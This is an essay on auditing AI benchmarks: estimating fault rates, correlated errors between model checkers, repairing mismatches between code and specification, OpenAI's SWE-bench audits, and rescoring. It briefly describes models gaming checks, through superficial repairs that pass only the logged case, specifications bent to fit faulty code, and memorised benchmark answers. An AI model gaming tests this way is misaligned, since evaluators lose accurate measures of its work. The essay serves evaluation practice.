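These limits assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only 80% of faulty games, ten apparently sound games are compatible with a fault rate of up to 32%. The result also depends on what counts as a fault. In one of the ten games, players divide a shared number by its prime factors. The code uses a fixed list of primes up to 50, so the game could fail if the number were very large. Verma and colleagues counted the game as correct and note that players can read about the list in the description of the moves. If it counted as a fault, the limit would rise to 39%.

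All ten sampled games were sound, which would happen less than one time in 1,000 if half of the games in gg-bench were faulty, so the benchmark is very unlikely to be that bad. But if one game in ten were faulty, a sample of ten would still contain no faulty games about a third of the time.

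## What automated checking cannot establish

Better models will raise a checker's recall, but it will still miss some faults for reasons that have little to do with its ability. The fault may not appear in the evidence, the specification may allow several readings, or the checker may depend on the same mistake as the code.

### Faults that no log contains

A log records only what happened in one run, so the earlier formula for random games also applies to logs. If a fault appears in a share *p* of episodes, the probability that none of *n* independent logs will show it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault in 1% of episodes, that probability is about 60% with 50 logs and 5% with 300. Keeping it at 5% takes roughly 3/*p* logs, so a fault that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

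Even these figures are optimistic. If the checker recognises the fault in only 80% of the logs that contain it, the chance of missing it in 300 logs rises from 5% to 9%. Episodes from the same model also tend to be similar, and *p* is zero if the harvest player always keeps to the limit.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provides real examples. The researchers had 27 students each write a program for the same missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran it on a million more. The last column below applies the formula to the observed failure rates, assuming that both sets of tests were equally demanding.

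| Fault | Failures in a million tests | Chance of passing 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| A function returns no value on one path | 607 | 89% |
| One wrong array index | 1,297 | 77% |
| All faults in the least reliable program | 9,656 | 14% |

Testers can trigger rare rules on purpose, using players that break them or writing a rare state directly into the program. This works well for rules that somebody has listed, but less well when nobody would guess the trigger. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi et al., 2026) examines model-written programs that control a simulated steel rolling mill, where each pass through the rollers thins a slab. A thicker slab should never get a smaller reduction, but the best program broke this rule. In one situation, it requested a reduction of 2.0 mm for a slab 7.00 mm thick, but only 0.7 mm for one 7.05 mm thick. The researchers' 200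 random inputs and seven hand-picked edge cases all missed this error.

Rare faults also do limited damage to a team's existing scores. A faulty rule that no scored run triggered can't have changed any of them, and a fault that affects 1% of runs can move an average pass rate by at most one percentage point. But later players may behave differently and trigger the fault more often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software. A benchmark can tolerate far more failures than such software can, so a few hundred well-chosen runs may be enough to test it.

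### Rules with more than one reading

The harvest rule allows at most 10 units a turn, but it doesn't specify whether units can be fractional. If a player requests 9.5 units, one program might grant 9.5, another might round down to 9, and a third might reject the request. None of them breaks the rule as written. A checker written for whole units will flag the first program, but the flag shows only that the checker and the program implement different readings of the rule.

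Careful editing reduces such gaps without eliminating them. Knight and Leveson rewrote their specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they thought none of the faults shared between programs came from the wording. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same document to coding agents and found an ambiguity in two of its conditions. Both conditions involve an angle between points, and a program can test either the interior angle or the one on the other side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, and in borderline cases the methods give different answers. The reference program used the interior angle, so programs that used the other one counted as wrong.

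Adding more checkers doesn't settle a case like this, because a majority only shows which reading is more common among them. Their disagreement can still point to the unclear rule, as CAISI found. Ambiguity explained only a small part of the failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Most came from geometry errors that were wrong under any reading of the document.

### When the generator and the checker make the same mistake

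A rebuilt environment or a second checker is useful only if it doesn't repeat the first model's mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this kind of independence in an experiment. *N-version programming* depends on such independence because it runs several separately written programs side by side and takes the majority answer.

The students came from two universities and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Of their 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the million tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them.

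About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Every shared fault that the researchers had analysed by then appeared at both universities. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment covers only one fairly small problem, but later work with language models suggests the same conclusion.

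When Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding agents, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one is sometimes enough. Using different agents helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents.

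#### How much another model family helps

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Each problem had one correct behaviour, so ambiguity played little part. Majority voting among five programs achieved 24% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed when one model wrote all five, and 44% when at least two models wrote them. Mixing prompts barely helped, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions, so changing the prompt is a poor substitute for changing the model. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limit of the allowed range.

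Models from different companies can share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. After accounting for accuracy, having the same provider raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on the other. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different providers.

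Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the same problem as a number of votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they provide as much information as this many independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, two checkers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges and three to about 1.7, and adding more can never raise the number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the correct answer in this study was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

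The choice of checker still matters. For *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on reasoning and knowledge questions. They found that checkers from another model family improved the results most and that models checking their own answers improved them least. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work but more useful for checking other families' work.

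That last result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors, because a stronger checker can catch more mistakes overall while the ones it misses are increasingly those the generator also misses. The three studies of answers and judgments did not test checking code against a specification, so their exact figures may not carry over.

Partial independence can still help. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million tests. Voting removed faults found in only one program, including those of a program that failed more than 10,000 times. It couldn't remove a fault that two of the three shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. A checker from another model family is therefore worth using, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a second independent opinion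 would be. The most important rules also need a check that doesn't rely on a model to interpret them, such as an existing test suite or an example worked out by hand.

### Checkers that follow the code

Showing a checker the code can also lead it to repeat the code's mistakes. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty model-written programs and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't seem to help. Even the tests written first missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to find.

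An automated checker can rely on the code instead of the requirement, even when it has both. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models contest problems in English together with human-written C programs. The models wrote a formal specification of what each program should do, and the tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met it. The prompts didn't mention that 903 of the programs were faulty. For those programs, a successful proof suggests that the specification doesn't match the problem, because a matching specification would have exposed the fault.

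The models wrote 1,730 valid specifications for the faulty programs, and 185 of these passed. Of those, 74 were too weak to exclude the fault. In the other 111, the model had written the program's faulty behaviour into the specification. This is like reading the harvest rule next to `min(request, 10)` and then writing that a request for 30 must receive 10.

Those 111 cases are 6% of the valid specifications, but the true share is probably higher. A specification counted as misled only if Frama-C could complete the proof, which it rarely could for programs with loops. Among programs without loops, the share was 14%. The classification is also approximate because it relied on automatic tests that agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

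In this study, having the model work out the expected behaviour before it saw the code, as suggested earlier for log checkers, alone raised the number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680. The model still saw the faulty program in the next step, which may have influenced it. Several rounds of repair raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer faithful specifications with repair than without it. When a proof fails, the model has to decide whether to change the specification, and changing it to fit a faulty program makes the result worse.

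The same study shows that a model can read faulty code and still reject it. In the HoarePrompt method, the model describes the program's state in ordinary language at each step and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, this method accepted 88% of the correct programs and only 6% of the faulty ones. Part of the difficulty therefore lies in writing formal specifications, since Frama-C could prove only 18% of those written for correct programs.

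### Faults in the checking tools

The software that sets up a mathematical proof can also have silent mismatches. Siboni and colleagues audited 174 model-written programs for their rolling mill. One part of the audit translates a program into formulas and uses the theorem prover Z3 to check whether a property holds for every valid input. The result is reliable only if the formulas describe the program that will actually run.

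One property was that a thicker slab must not get a smaller reduction. The audit at first "proved" this for 63 programs, including the best one, which breaks the rule in the example above. The translator couldn't handle the step in which that program chooses its reduction, so it kept the variable's earlier value, 0. A reduction that is always 0 never gets smaller as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 correctly proved the property for the faulty translation, not the original program. After the researchers corrected the translator, Z3 could no longer decide the property for any of the 174 programs, and random tests found violations in 13.

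The audit had also reported a second property as proved for all 174 programs, because the check compared a fixed formula with itself. The corrected check proved it for 98. Other bugs caused false alarms. The test inputs didn't match the real environment, which made 22 programs appear to break rules they actually followed.

The researchers found these errors when they ran the audit on the whole collection, and they conclude that verification tools need testing too. Planted mismatches can test these tools as well, with at least one for each property, written with the same kinds of code as the programs under review. A tool should also report "unknown" when it can't interpret part of a program, as the corrected translator does. Even a sound tool can reach the wrong verdict if the log it reads mixes the grader's actions with the player's.

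Tests of the checker also need checking. In practice, the checking can end with examples small enough for a person to verify by hand. These examples won't prove that the tool is right about everything, but they would have exposed both false proofs in this audit.

### Code that matches the wrong specification

The rolling mill also shows that a program can satisfy every safety rule and still fail at its task. Z3 proved that none of the 174 programs ever makes the slab too thin, exceeds the limit on a single reduction or requests a negative reduction. These proofs still held after the audit was corrected. Yet the best program failed to finish five of 42 jobs outside the range used to develop it.

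In one of these jobs, the program had to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm. When the slab reached 5.400015 mm, the mill allowed a reduction of at most 3.4 mm. The program finishes a job in one pass if the remaining reduction is within the limit, but the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick, so it requested a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until time ran out.

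No rule in the audit required the program to make progress. One more rule would have caught the fault by requiring the program to request a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm reduction. The safety rules also left out the force and torque that result from each action, and the same program exceeded the mill's limits on these 13 times in 81 test jobs.

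A benchmark can have a similar gap between its rules and its purpose. Suppose the harvest code now rejects every request above 10, as the specification requires, and its author wants to measure restraint. A request above 10 earns nothing, so a player trying only to maximise its score will also ask for 10 each turn. The stock never runs out, so the player has no reason to take less. A score of 100 shows that the player understood the rule, but we can't tell from it whether the player was restrained or greedy. The instructions, the code and the grader all agree, so comparing them won't reveal the problem.

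Haeri and Ghelichi warn that people easily mistake a passing test suite for proof that code is correct, and they conclude that writing a correct specification still requires a person. A model can help by suggesting missing rules or unusual players. The benchmark's author can also write down its purpose and predict how a few scripted players should rank before running them. If the author expects a restrained player to beat a greedy one but both score 100, the specification needs to change. The author still has to decide which player should score higher.

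## Deciding which side is wrong, repairing it and scoring again

A flag shows only that two parts of a benchmark don't match. For example, a checker may flag a request for 30 units in the harvest game because it received 10 when the rule requires 0. Changing the code, the rule or the checker would remove the flag, but each change would produce a different benchmark, so someone has to find out which part is wrong before repairing anything.

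### From a flag to a diagnosis

The first step is to reproduce the flag with the shortest run that still shows the disagreement. For the harvest line, one turn is enough, with a starting total of 0 and a request for 30, after which the new total can be compared with the required one. The next step is to save the code version, seed, starting state and both results, because this run will serve as a permanent test after the repair.

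Repeating the run a few times can show whether the result varies. *Veritas*, which certifies graders before relying on their verdicts, requires three repeated runs to agree. It also sets aside any task whose reference solution fails on the paper's own installation, since the installation may be at fault.

Next, someone works out the required result from the original rule, before reading the code or the checker's explanation. The faulty part is then usually clear:

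| What the short run shows | Part at fault | Harvest example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is clear and the new state breaks it | Environment | A request for 30 adds 10 units |
| The state is right but the score is wrong | Grader | The grader adds up requests |
| The player's instructions differ from the original rule | Instructions | They promise to trim large requests |
| The rule allows several results, or an absurd one | Specification | A request for 9.5 or −5 units |
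| A test demands something that the rule doesn't | Test | It expects the exact message "limit exceeded" |
| Everything agrees with the rule | Checker | It flags a request for exactly 10 |

The test is worth checking as carefully as the code, because faulty tests caused about half of the failures in the generated online shops and airline systems described earlier.

A task can also go wrong after its release. *Benchmarks as Software* describes repairing 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which come from individual contributors rather than a generation pipeline. In 12 of the 28, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed, which the paper calls *task drift*. The cheaper model auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the team relied on rerunning the reference solutions.

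Before repairing one task, it is worth checking which others use the same code. The team audited 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, and found that two bugs in shared grading code affected 13 of them.

### Changing the rule to fit the code

Suppose the short run confirms that the harvest game reduces a request for 30 to 10. The quickest repair is to edit the rule to read "the game reduces any larger request to 10". The code and the specification then agree, so an accurate checker will pass them. Deleting the test that exposed the fault also removes the flag.

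| Change | Score for always asking for 30 | What a score of 100 means |
|---|---|---|
| The code refuses large requests | 0 | The player asked for exactly 10 every turn |
| The rule allows trimming | 100 | The player asked for at least 10 every turn |
| Someone deletes the test | 100 | The same, but the instructions still threaten a refusal |

If the author wanted to test whether models respect a limit, only the first change preserves the purpose of the game. If the author had always intended trimming, the rule text was wrong and the second change is right. Reviewers can't tell from the code which the author intended, but they can tell from a statement of purpose written before the mismatch was flagged.

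Maintainers of real benchmarks face the same choice. Before the official repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0, released as Terminal-Bench 2.1, the company Z.ai published its own corrected version. When an instruction and its test didn't match, Z.ai edited the instruction to state what the test checked. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the test so that it would accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* argues that stating what the grader checks gives the player part of the solution, while relaxing the grader keeps the task as hard as its contributor intended.

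This is a sensible default for tests that are too strict, but some hidden requirements are worth keeping. In the database task mentioned earlier, the grader required the database file to stay unchanged. The maintainers kept that requirement and added it to the instructions.

An automatic system needs a fixed rule for deciding which side is wrong. The repair loop for generated websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* treats the database as correct, so when two pages show different prices, it copies the database's price to both. This makes the pages consistent, but the price may still be wrong. If the database lists the wireless mouse at $34.99, the task of buying it for under $30 becomes impossible. The loop would detect this problem because it continues until every task has a working sequence of actions, but it would miss a wrong price that left the task solvable.

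### Letting a model make the repair

The *AgentOmnia* pipeline repairs its generated environments at three levels. It first fixes environments that fail to load or that start in an inconsistent state. It then fixes individual tools, using simple scripts for problems such as missing imports. When a trial run shows that a tool doesn't match its description, a repair model uses the run's log and the tool's code to rewrite the tool. Finally, the pipeline fixes tools that work separately but produce an invalid state together. The pipeline discards any part that still fails after several attempts.

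In the harvest game, the repair model would receive a log entry with a request for 30 and an increase of 10, along with the line `min(request, 10)`. An ordinary repair loop would give it no such evidence. But the repair can still go wrong in several ways, and each of these lines illustrates one:

- `granted = 0 if request == 30 else min(request, 10)` satisfies the checker without implementing the rule. It refuses the one request in the log and still trims a request for 31.
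- `granted = request if request < 10 else 0` fixes the reported fault and adds another, because it refuses a request for exactly 10.

Both lines pass if the pipeline repeats only the flagged run. It can catch the first by withholding some test values, such as 11, 31 and 1,000, from the repair model, and the second by rerunning all the earlier tests, including those that the old code passed. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), which plants bugs in games that people have verified, counts a repair only if it fixes the faulty behaviour and preserves what was correct before.

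People make superficial repairs too. Some fixes proposed for Terminal-Bench, for example, just loosened a text pattern in the grader until a particular solution passed. A repaired grader should therefore be tested on new wrong solutions as well as on the correct one it used to reject. *Veritas* includes another check that suits repaired graders, which is to delete one of the grader's conditions and see whether the verdict on any saved run changes. If no verdict changes, the saved runs don't test that condition.

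The pipeline may also change the description when it should change the code. For one family of tasks, AgentOmnia has a model write a task together with a program that solves it. After debugging the program, the pipeline runs it and revises the task description to match what happened. This is reasonable for training data, where a slightly different task may be just as useful, but in a benchmark it could make a fault in the environment part of the specification.

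The order of repairs also matters, because one fault can cause several flags. The website repair loop ranks faults by severity, how many other faults depend on them, how many pages and tasks they affect, and how much work they take to fix. It repairs a fault only after dealing with those it depends on, and changes only the parts named in the report. Small changes are easier to review, but they still need a full retest, because a correct change to one tool can break another that relied on the old behaviour.

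The Terminal-Bench team left the final decision to people. Its agents could propose changes but not apply them, and each run stopped after five rounds of repair. A separate agent challenged the diagnosis and checked whether the fix addressed the underlying fault. The pipeline then rebuilt the task and ran the reference solution, and a maintainer reviewed the result. This review was necessary because the published precision and recall imply that the system flagged 35 tasks, of which only 20 were among the 28 that the maintainers eventually repaired. Even that overlap somewhat overstates the system's accuracy, because the system had helped to choose the repairs.

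### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI has published the two most detailed accounts of people settling such disputes. Both concern coding benchmarks built from real GitHub projects. Their review methods also apply to generated environments, but their fault rates don't, because people wrote the software and most of the tests in these projects.

#### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every reported fault.

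They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a specific implementation detail. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but its description covered only one of them. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

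The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, and this audit didn't cover the 362 tasks outside that group. Still, 82 is about four times the 21 tasks in which the files-only model audit described earlier found major issues. The engineers may have applied stricter criteria, but they also had the advantage of starting with tasks that repeated failures had already marked as suspicious.

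The audit also found that models had been trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning contained information about it from the release notes of a later version of the software. A task with an unfair test can therefore have a respectable pass rate because some models were trained on the answer. Correcting the tests wouldn't have undone that training. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

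#### SWE-Bench Pro

A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported the same trouble in the successor, based on an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In one task, the tests required wrong behaviour. The project's "is not one of" operator had worked exactly like "is one of" until the developers corrected it, and the benchmark had copied the tests from before the correction. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false. The original code presumably passes this test, so running the reference solution wouldn't have exposed the fault, which is apparent only from the meaning of the operator's name.

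OpenAI then audited all 731 public tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed.

In one review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each flagged task several times independently. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project, which helped them distinguish a missing requirement from one that a player could infer from nearby code. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark).

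In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged it from the description, tests and reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to simply agree with the filter. They labelled the type and severity of each fault and sent disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

The faults fell into four main types:

- Tests that enforce details missing from the description and reject working solutions.
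- Descriptions that omit requirements which the tests enforce and a player couldn't reasonably infer.
- Tests that cover too little of the requested feature and accept incomplete solutions.
- Descriptions that point the player towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate leaves out any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The engineers also reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how often they would have called a sound task broken.

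Models can also pass broken tasks. The best model had reached 80.3% on the public tasks. If the engineers were right that only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, that model must have passed at least two in five of the broken ones. Some of those passes may come from lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorised solutions, so a high top score is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### Which runs to repeat

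After a repair, the old scores may need one of three treatments. Terminal-Bench has built them into its version numbers since version 4.0. A change in the first number means that everyone must *rerun* their models, a change in the second means that they can *regrade* old runs, and a change in the third means that they can *reuse* the old scores. The harvest game has an example of each:

| Change | Could the player have acted differently? | Treatment |
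|---|---|---|
| The environment refuses large requests | Yes, it would have seen a refusal | Rerun |
| The player's instructions state the limit correctly | Yes | Rerun |
| The grader adds up grants instead of requests | No | Regrade from the log |
| The documentation has a corrected spelling | No | Reuse |

Giving the player more time or memory also requires a rerun. In version 4.0, the maintainers changed the time limits, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, so they raised the first part of the version number.

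After a change to the environment, replaying the old actions in the repaired version shows which runs it affects. If every observation is the same as before, the player would have had no reason to act differently. Keeping those runs and repeating only the rest biases the result. Suppose a player breaks the limit by asking for 30 in 50 of its 100 harvest runs, and only those 50 are affected. If they are repeated, the player will probably keep to the limit in about 25 of them, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. The final set will then contain about 25 runs that break the rule, when it should contain about 50. Repeating all 100 avoids this bias. Continuing each affected run from the first environment response that would have been different takes less computation, but the software must be able to restore the player and the game to that point.

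Regrading is much cheaper because it doesn't call the tested model again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to do it in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. A single command applies a new grader to a saved log, which must contain everything the new grader needs. By default, the command writes a new file with the new scores next to the old ones for comparison. Regrading can go wrong, as it did with τ²-bench's telecom runs, so it is wise to check first that the old grader reproduces the old scores from the log.

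Results can vary between reruns even when nothing has changed, as they did in the card-game benchmark described earlier. Rerunning some unaffected tasks at the same time measures this variation, which helps show how much of a change in score comes from the repair.

Old and new scores shouldn't appear in one ranking without a warning. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the policy for a collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, gives each task a number that increases whenever a bug fix, new scoring rule, edited prompt or other change could make results incomparable. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* offers two ways to restore a fair comparison: run the older models on the new version, or run the new models on the old one. The second is often cheaper, but if the new version repaired a mismatch, it compares the models on a test known to be faulty.

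### What to publish

A correction should list every changed task, the part that changed and the reason, with old and new results from the same models. *Benchmarks as Software* does this for all 28 repaired tasks. These four examples give average pass rates across the tested agents:

| Task | Changed part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `polyglot-c-py` | Test | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| `install-windows-3.11` | Instructions and test | 0.0% | 23.3% |
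| `query-optimize` | Instructions and time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| `overfull-hbox` | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

A broken build had left the last task's grader without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong outputs that the repaired version rejects. Publishing only the overall average would have hidden this, since most of the large changes were increases. Across 19 agents, scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and rankings by up to three places. The maintainers record changes in difficulty but don't adjust a repaired task to restore its old pass rate, which would reintroduce the effect of the fault.

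Each score should also include the environment and grader versions, and a note on whether it comes from a new run, a regraded log or an unchanged result. The change log in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a good example because, for most updates, it records whether existing scores should change. After a major upgrade in February 2026, Epoch AI retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

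The report should also include unresolved flags and the most they could change a score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. A team can similarly give each score twice, first counting all the doubtful tasks as failures and then counting them all as passes. If 5 of 100 tasks are in doubt, the two scores will be five points apart, and resolving those tasks could erase a two-point lead.

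Rejected flags are also worth publishing, with the reason for each rejection. Terminal-Bench's maintainers keep a public record of which reported issues they confirmed and which they judged to be false alarms. The next auditor can then check those decisions without repeating the investigation, and can reopen one if new evidence turns up.
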